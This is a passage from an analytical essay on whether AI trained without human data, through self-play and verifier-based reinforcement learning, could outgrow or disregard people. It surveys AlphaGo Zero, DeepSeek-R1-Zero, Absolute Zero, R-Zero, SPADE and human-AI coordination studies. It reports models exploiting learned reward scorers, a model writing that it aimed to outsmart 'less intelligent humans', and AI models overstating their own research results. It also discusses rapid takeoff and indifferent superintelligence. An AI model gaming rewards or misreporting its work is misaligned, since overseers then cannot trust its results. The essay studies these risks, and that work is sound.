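Go also helps a learner in two less obvious ways. A game between two beginners still has a winner, so even AlphaGo Zero's random first games contained some information about which moves were better. Random typing practically never proves a theorem, and a learner that always fails gets no information about how to improve. The program can also play a copy of itself, which is always an opponent of the right strength. Theorems don't get harder as the learner improves, so outside games somebody or something has to keep supplying problems of suitable difficulty.

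The restrictions Marcus pointed out have mattered less. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, which involves chance and hidden information, after learning by self-play with a different algorithm.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on general AI

Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event known as "foom". In his October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence that this could happen.

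Yudkowsky's argument relied on the program's simplicity and speed. As he understood Hanson, AI would need much accumulated knowledge about each field and specialized components from many companies, which would keep any one system from quickly getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero had a single network, and it played better without the tactics that people had worked out over centuries. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any professional, and none of them had needed to redesign itself.

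Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He expected the objection that the wider world is full of facts that take a long time to learn. He argued that people pick up those facts from each other, so it would be strange if an AI could not absorb them quickly too.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or a good method for sorting lists. Such tools are superhuman at what they do, and he expected researchers to keep finding more of them. But people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, so finding another one is little evidence of whether a few simple tools will ever be enough for the whole economy. Hanson had estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI of that breadth might take centuries. He agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

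Progress since then has been much faster than that estimate suggested. Language models also support Yudkowsky's view that one fairly simple method can cover a very wide range of tasks and absorb human knowledge quickly. However, they gained their breadth by training on human writing, while AlphaGo Zero used no human data. The most general systems so far therefore differ from AlphaGo Zero on the point that matters for the second step.

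Neither side's argument depends on an AI's attitude to people. If Yudkowsky is right about rapid progress, people would have less time to correct an AI with bad goals, but speed alone would not give it bad goals.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and learning with a verifier

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first imitating people's worked solutions.

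For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A verifier compares the final result of each answer with the known solution or, if the task is to write a program, runs the program on a set of tests. The model also gets a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. Nobody scores the reasoning itself. Training then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

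$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

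The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

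These habits grew through trial and error, but DeepSeek had first pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books, including a large amount of mathematics and code. The researchers write that this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve about one contest problem in six. If it had started with random parameters, as AlphaGo Zero did, all 16 answers would have been gibberish and failed.

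The results also show how much the method depends on a reliable verifier. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, went through further training stages that included conversational examples and rewards for helpfulness. These stages barely changed its score on the AIME problems, from 77.9% to 79.8%, but raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers ordinary requests, from 24.7% to 87.6%. DeepSeek's researchers had avoided scoring reasoning with a neural network because they had seen models exploit such scorers in long training runs. They called tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, an open challenge for the method.

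### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

DeepSeek-R1-Zero still needed a collection of questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement by training a model to write its own questions. They argued that problems written by people are in limited supply, and that a system that had surpassed people might learn little from them.

Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is one language model that both sets puzzles and solves them. Each round has four stages:

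1. **Propose.** The model looks at some of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. **Check.** A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. **Solve.** The model sees the puzzle with one part missing and tries to supply that part.
4. **Score.** The computer runs the code again to see whether the answer works.

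If the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, the input [1, 2] gives 6. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that gives 6, in which case [3] is also correct. It may instead get several inputs and outputs, with a short description, and have to write the program.

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The reward for proposing a puzzle depends on $s$, the share of the model's own attempts at it that succeed:

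$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the model solves in one attempt out of eight, 0.5 for one that it solves in four out of eight, and nothing for impossible or trivial puzzles. The puzzles therefore have to get harder as the solver improves, just as an evenly matched opponent in Go does. Training the proposer helped only moderately. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to solve puzzles had an average score of 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method.

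The best-known version started from a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in code. Its average score on standard tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems scored 48.6. Its coding score rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code puzzles.

Zhao and colleagues' term "zero data" refers only to the training stage they added to a model already pretrained on a large amount of human-written text and code. The results depended heavily on that starting point, whereas AlphaGo Zero's method needed no prior skill. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. When the researchers applied the same method to Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, its average rose only from 16.0 to 19.2. Reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics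 problems raised the same Llama model's average to 20.5.

### The remark about "less intelligent humans"

At training step 132, while planning a puzzle, the Llama version also wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". That line is why this work looks relevant to how an AI might see people. Zhao and colleagues called the line an "uh-oh moment", reported seeing several worrying passages from this model, and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

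The line came from a task that called for outsmarting somebody. The instructions had asked for a program whose behaviour would be hard to work out, as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and the reward for proposing puzzles was highest for those that the solver usually failed. The line is therefore poor evidence that an AI that learned without people had come to look down on them.

The rest of the sentence came from the model's earlier pretraining on human text. The model practiced on short programs and their inputs and outputs, and no human took part. Those puzzles could not have taught it the English word "humans" or the idea that humans are less intelligent than machines. Because it learned both from human text, Marcus's warning about fluent mimicry applies here too.

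Self-play could still have made such remarks more common by rewarding puzzles that happened to follow boastful plans. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a position paper that surveys the field, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) worry that repeated rounds might strengthen such patterns because nobody corrects the reasoning. Researchers would have to count the remarks before and after training to find out. Even if the remarks became more common, self-play would be amplifying something that came from human text.

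### Self-play for language models in 2026

The Absolute Zero Reasoner relied on a computer to run its puzzles and check its answers. Several later systems try to use less outside checking. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a model and trained one to set problems for the other. Nobody supplies the answers, so the solver attempts each problem many times and the system treats its most common answer as correct. Huang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning.

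A majority vote only measures agreement, though, and a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. The problems can also be faulty. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used a stronger model to judge samples of 200 problems over five rounds of R-Zero. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse by keeping problems on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agreed. That range was meant to indicate suitable difficulty, but a badly posed problem can also produce disagreement. When the researchers repaired the faulty problems and trained a model on them, it averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.54 for the same model trained on the originals.

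*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does without right answers, so that a model can practise tasks such as giving advice or writing. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a hint. Another, the generator, answers the request with and without the hint. The system then measures how much the hint lowers the probability of the unaided answer. If the hint halves the probability of every token in that answer, the measure is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The proposer gets a larger reward for a larger drop, and the generator learns to prefer its hinted answers.

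This method assumes that an answer written with a hint is usually better. Nothing outside the system checks this, and the paper's mathematical guarantee also holds only if errors are few. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose slightly, from 33.95 to 35.43 for one model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for another. The second round added nothing to the first round's gain in mathematics. R-Zero, tested on the same models, improved the first model's mathematics score more but lowered both models' overall averages.

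The proposer also depended on human data to follow its instructions, which were to write a request "that a real user might ask a capable assistant". A model can do this only because pretraining has given it a good idea of what people ask for.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest of these results. Its model writes whole games as computer programs, with rules, several turns and a scoring procedure, and then learns to play them. The model also writes a hint for each game, and its reward for designing the game depends partly on how much the hint improves its play. This favours games that it can't yet win but could learn to. Training on these games raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight other tests from 50.2 to 58.3, while training on the best fixed collection of games raised it only to 53.0.

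SPADE, however, still relies on human ideas, because the model designs its games after reading passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. When Liu and colleagues ran a version without the documents, a measure of the games' diversity dropped from 0.68 to 0.04, and at one point the model produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. This version's best average was 53.5, so more than half of the improvement disappeared. A language model left to invent its own tasks tends to repeat the kinds it was already likely to produce. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules generate an enormous variety of positions from an empty board.

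Yu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found that work on self-play for language models concentrated on tasks with checkable answers. They also report that models commonly plateau when they repeatedly train on answers they have selected themselves. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or lowered it. A plateau isn't inevitable, since SPADE was still ahead of competing methods late in a 400-step run, but SPADE kept receiving new human documents.

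When no verifier exists, developers often use another language model as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria, which is about chance or worse, and from 64% to 84% with them. A model trained against such a judge for a long time has many mistakes it can exploit.

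### Proofs and experiments

These systems are small, and their modest gains are weak evidence of how far AI can go with a verifier. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

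Results like these go beyond human data, because nobody had written down the solutions. They are good evidence that AI can surpass the people it learned from in a subject where a computer can recognize success, but they are not evidence that it can do so without first learning from people. The problems came from human mathematics, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 of them, mostly with a single prompt each. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether anyone had reason to care about the theorem.

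In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), however, the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, although they already knew of the human method.

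The task has a score, because anyone can train a model with the new method and measure the result. But each measurement takes time and money, so the AI could not try millions of ideas as AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. The models' reports also overstated their results, which is a poor sign for any system that must judge its own work. Still, the test covered one method on a limited budget, and cheaper experiments or better judgement about which to run could change the result.

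### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

The researchers behind most of these systems try to use less human data. David Silver wants to go much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. They wrote that high-quality human text is running out and by definition lacks new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries. An AI that learns from experience would, in their view, produce more and better data as it improved.

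DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, one of the main examples in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", supports a more moderate conclusion than the paper draws. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Most of its data came from its own experience, but because it started from human work, it resembles the first AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero.

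Silver made another argument in an interview with *Wired* in April 2026. An AI trained on the writings of a society in which everyone believes the Earth is flat will learn that the Earth is flat. Unless it can make its own observations, it may not correct this mistake, however intelligent it becomes. Our own writings probably contain similar mistakes that nobody has noticed.

The argument works well against pure imitation but is less conclusive against an AI that reasons about what it has read, because people write down observations as well as beliefs. Aristotle argued that the Earth was round partly from the curved shadow it casts on the Moon during an eclipse, and partly from reports that travellers to the north and south see different stars. An AI could find such reports in flat-earthers' books and notice the conflict, much as Hinton expects language models to learn from contradictions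 among their beliefs. It would be unable to correct the error only if nobody had ever made the decisive observation.

Even then, the AI would need a telescope or a ship to make its own observations, and it would have no reason to discard the books. Human scientists correct their predecessors by first learning from them and then checking their claims. The flat-earth example shows that human data can be insufficient, but the second step of the inference requires that an AI could acquire general abilities without any human data.

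Learning from experience can still involve human data. An assistant that improves by working with someone for a year learns from human data, even though nobody produced it for training. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, users' feedback helps guide the rewards. To avoid human data completely, an AI would have to learn from simulators, scientific instruments or other machines.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build AI that learns without human data. To succeed, it will need a substitute for what pretraining gave the systems described above. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could earn its first rewards because it already solved some problems, and SPADE kept inventing new games because it kept reading. In Go, the rules provided both the early rewards and the variety. A sufficiently rich simulated world might provide both for general abilities, since animals acquired theirs without reading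 anything, though that took hundreds of millions of years of evolution in the real world.

If an AI learned entirely in simulated worlds, its knowledge of people would depend on what those worlds contained. A language model learns about people's habits, mistakes and conventions from text during training, before anyone uses it. An AI trained only with copies of itself would have to learn all of this once it began working with people.

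## How agents trained only with each other perform with people

AlphaGo Zero could beat people without learning anything about them because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where one policy can be safe against every possible opponent. The policies that self-play finds are no longer safe in this way when players have to cooperate or when there are more than two players. Agents trained only with each other have often done badly when researchers paired them with people.

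### Why self-play is enough in two-player zero-sum games

Let $u(x, y)$ be a player's average score when it uses policy $x$ and its opponent uses policy $y$. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent's average score is $-u(x, y)$. Two policies $x^*$ and $y^*$ form an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Since the opponent cannot gain by leaving $y^*$, every other policy $y$ it might use satisfies

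$$u(x^*, y) \;\ge\; u(x^*, y^*) = v.$$

A player that uses $x^*$ therefore averages at least $v$, the value of the game, against any $y$, whether it belongs to a copy, another program or a person. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker this way. With enough computing power, sound self-play methods approach an equilibrium, and in a balanced game an equilibrium policy does not lose on average.

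In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each option a third of the time. It breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock and would lose every time to paper. Knowing how people play could therefore increase a player's winnings, but the player doesn't need that knowledge to avoid losing. Go programs only come close to an equilibrium, so they can still suffer defeats like KataGo's.

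*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to show what changes when an AI that expects perfect play cooperates with a person instead of competing. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch where it will get 3 points if the person replies perfectly, but the person makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the branch where perfect play by both would earn 8, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

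### Why the guarantee fails with partners and third players

An agent trained in self-play can do badly with people even when they make no mistakes. Suppose two partners choose left or right at the same time, and score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria. An agent that settled on right in self-play scores 1 with a copy of itself, but averages 0.2 with people if 80% of them choose left.

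In general, an agent that goes left with probability $p$ has an average score with these people of

$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

The best an agent can do with people is always go left, which scores 0.8. An agent can't learn this through self-play, because left and right work equally well between copies and random differences early in training determine which side it settles on. If half of all training runs settle on each side, the resulting agents average 0.5 with people. An agent that watched three people and copied the majority would go left about 90% of the time and average about 0.74.

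More training doesn't help, since the agent already has a perfect score with its copy. Bakhtin and colleagues write that in cooperative games, self-play doesn't guarantee good performance with people, even with infinite computing and memory. For example, they say, agents that learned to talk only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that self-play also explores less in cooperative games than in zero-sum ones. In a zero-sum game, each side gains by finding a weakness in the other, so the learner keeps meeting new strategies. But partners in a cooperative game gain nothing by trying a new convention once they have one that works.

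With three players, the guarantee can fail even if the points add up to zero. Suppose each player chooses left or right, and anyone who is alone on a side gives one point to each of the others. Everyone going right is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose two points. An agent that learned to go right by playing copies of itself breaks even with them, but it loses two points every round when it plays with two people who go left. Self-play still succeeded in six-player poker, probably because poker gives players little room to cooperate.

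### Self-taught cooks in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily block each other.

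The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population that practised together. They also collected about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two models to imitate the players. They used one model as the training partner for a third kind of agent and kept the other for testing. The agents trained without human data did very well with agents of the same type and much worse with the test model.

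The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation of people scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It clearly outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its lead was smaller than in the simulated tests, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them, which the imitation could not do.

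Those habits were often rigid. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and it waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data would usually go only one way round, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues did not rule out one other explanation. The model that imitated people behaved rather randomly, so practising with it may have helped the agent simply by exposing it to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent in many different kitchens.

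### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to lay down cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from each other. The rules limit each hint to a colour or a number, but partners can agree that it means something more.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that agents trained through self-play form agreements about what signals mean that outsiders cannot follow. In one pair of separately trained agents, the first used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Self-play agents scored an average of 23.97 when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with other agents trained in the same way.

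Their remedy, other-play, also uses no human data. It relies on the fact that swapping the colours leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged. In each training game, the program shuffles the colour names separately for each partner, so that one agent's red may be the other's blue. If $J$ is the average score of two policies together and $\phi$ is a random relabelling, then ordinary self-play maximizes $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and other-play maximizes

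$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

the average over all relabellings. A private code that gives red a special meaning stops working, so the agents have to rely on hints that make sense without one. Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
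|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. When two people played the same deck, one with each agent, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three (p = 0.004). The test was small, but the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained copies that differed only in their random starting point, so even good coordination among separately trained programs did not carry over to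 people.

Other-play works best when one option stands out. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They win 1 point if they choose the same lever, except that one lever pays only 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine. An agent trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a partner can also identify. But in the left-right game neither side stands out, and an agent can't work out from the rules that most people go left. It has to observe what people do, just as a newcomer to a country has to see which side of the road people drive on.

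Hanabi players have many such customs. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues call play with people an unsolved problem, although programs playing with themselves had averaged 24.61 out of 25. They built artificial partners from more than 100,000 games between people on a website whose members share many conventions. Methods with and without human data had significant difficulty playing with these partners, as did a player based on DeepSeek-R1.

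### Alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed so that no player can win without help from others. The experiments here used a version without conversation, so players could signal their intentions only through their moves.

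In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, where the zero-sum guarantee applies. DORA averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against leading human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Another program, trained specifically to exploit DORA, won 90.5% of its games against it, which shows that DORA had not reached an exact equilibrium.

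In the full game, seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program trained on human games, averaged 11.0%, while one SearchBot against six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. DORA was clearly a skilled player, but it had learned by playing only with copies of itself. A single DORA also did poorly against six copies from a separate training run, averaging between 3% and 8%.

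The researchers' next program, Diplodocus, stayed close to human play throughout its training. They first trained a network to imitate people, and it gave each possible action $a$ a probability $\tau(a)$. The program then looked for a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected score, where $Q(a)$ is the predicted score after action $a$. The second measures how far the policy departs from human habits, and it is zero if the two are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy has $\pi(a)$ proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

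Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and the program predicts a score of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it chooses A about 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it almost always chooses B. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of $\lambda$, some closer to human habits and some more focused on scoring. It chooses its own moves with a small $\lambda$, so it can depart from human habits while still expecting other players to follow them.

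Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people. The tournament also included BRBot, a program trained to play well against imitations of people. Each of the 200 games had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The ranks below are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | Use of human games in training | Average score | Rank |
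|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Kept close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Kept close to human play, more loosely | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practised against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much more certain. DORA dominated the two-player game, but in this tournament it scored roughly what an average participant would.

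Starting from human games was not enough to keep a program compatible with people. In games against a mix of other programs, a version that started from human games and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15% on average, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Its play had drifted from human play during training. The same could happen to other AI systems that start from human data and then train for a long time without it.

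### Training for unfamiliar partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that an agent trained without human data can work well with people. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play in an Overcooked kitchen. It saves a copy of each agent at the beginning, middle and end of training, which gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. A new agent then practises with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

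The researchers recruited 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or an agent trained with imitations of people (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it as a partner, although its lead over the agent trained with imitations of people was narrow (p = 0.047).

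The half-trained and untrained partners were essential. Paired with an imitation of a person, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. People are slow and make mistakes, and an agent trained only with experts is not prepared for this.

The experiment disproves any general claim that agents need human data to cooperate well with people. It is weaker evidence that human data adds nothing, because the competing agent had so little of it. Strouse and colleagues collected five games between people for each kitchen and used half of this data for that agent's training partner, less than a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. They also chose which agents to try with people partly by testing them with other partners, including one that imitated people.

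An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play also needs to know what its partner is trying to achieve. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient way to score. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and the agent spoils it. All of the agent's practice partners had learned to maximize the score, so it had never practiced with one that was trying to make tomato soup.

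Jha and colleagues later ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained a single agent by self-play in kitchens from a random generator that can make about $10^{17}$ of them. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with a varied population of partners, and participants rated it the best to cooperate with. Varied surroundings can evidently substitute in part for varied partners, perhaps because habits that suit only one kitchen no longer help. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also report good results with people after creating variations of a task by blocking some of its situations.

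But training in varied surroundings doesn't remove every convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task close to the left-right game, in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained with Jha and colleagues' method did well with its usual partner, even when the goals moved to new places. When the partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as an agent that had practised with varied partners in varied surroundings.

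Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with their agent and five others in two kitchens. Theirs scored highest, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of the others had trained in them. They had trained it to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what the partner does, and it predicted people's movements better than chance without having learned from human games. Its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely matched how much experience people said they had. Paired with a novice program, it tended to complete one pot of soup by itself, while with an expert it more often relied on the partner to help fill another.

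Adapting during play can solve a problem that reasoning in advance cannot. If the left-right game lasts ten rounds, an agent that starts at random and then repeats its partner's last move will average 9.5 points with a partner who always picks the same side. The agent needs no human data in training, but it still has to learn about the person it is playing with.

Training on human data does not guarantee this ability either. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) that leading language models struggle to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games, partly because they reason poorly about what the partner believes. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether one model could pass a word to another through a clue, using 30 pairs of words on which models always succeeded with their own copies. When Google's Gemini 3.1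 Pro or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave clues to a different model, the success rate was between 53% and 83%. These experiments paired models with each other, so they don't measure how well the models would do with people.

### Predicting people and caring about them

An agent whose success depends on people often does worse if it has never learned about them, so it has a reason to learn. In the left-right game, self-play agents average 0.5 points a round, and knowing what people usually do would raise that to 0.8. An AI trained without people's help may therefore still need them as a source of data once it works with them. Success at Go is not evidence against this, because playing Go well doesn't require such information.

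This reason applies only when an agent has to work with people, which supports those who worry about AI. The left-right agent scores at most 0.8 with people but 1 with its copy. The self-play Hanabi agent averages about 24 points with itself and about 9 with a person. If such an agent could choose its partners, it would earn more reward by choosing copies of itself, and it could avoid learning about people. The agents in these experiments could not choose their partners.

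A more basic objection is that an AI can learn to predict people without caring about them. This is correct, and Diplomacy is a good example. Diplodocus uses its model of human play to win supply centres from people, and a player who can predict an ally's next move also knows when the ally will be easiest to attack. Strouse and colleagues write that their method has "no guarantees" of serving a partner's preferences or welfare. The objection limits how reassuring these experiments can be, but it doesn't make superhuman performance without human data a good reason to think an AI could come to see people as unnecessary, because people can still matter to that AI as a source of information.

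Self-play agents have difficulty with unfamiliar partners of any kind, including other machines, as the separate runs of DORA and the Hanabi agents did. Their poor coordination with people is therefore not a judgement that people are unnecessary. The agent that keeps bumping into a person in the ring-shaped kitchen is following a route that worked with its copy. Such agents can still do harm. A self-driving car that had learned in simulation to drive on the right would be dangerous in London, even if nothing in its training had concerned the worth of people.

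## Where an AI's goals come from if it does not learn from people

If knowing about people does not by itself give an AI any regard for them, that regard has to come from something else in its training. A language model may pick up some of it from the human text it imitates. An AI that learns without human data has no such text, and this is the best support for the fourth step of the inference, that the AI would not value people for their own sake.

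### The orthogonality thesis

Intelligence alone does not determine what an agent wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a goal sought for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. There are exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

AlphaZero's designers set its goal by scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If they swapped the scores, the same search and training would produce a program skilled at losing.

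The thesis gives us reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that people matter and then treat them well. An AI could know everything that moral philosophers have written and use it only to predict what they will write next. Some philosophers would object that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without feeling some pull to act on it. They may be right, but an AI can be very good at achieving its goals without grasping moral truths in that sense.

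Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. An AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably be indifferent to people, because most of the goals one could write down do not mention them. But nobody chooses an AI's goals at random, so this doesn't show how likely a real AI is to be indifferent.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, expects powerful ones to be ruthless, but he rejects the idea that their minds would be random. "Minds don't just appear out of nowhere", he writes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. His argument starts from how different kinds of AI learn.

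### Why Byrnes expects indifference

Byrnes gave the argument in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton. It begins with an unusual feature of language models. Pretraining shows the model some text, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, and raises

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

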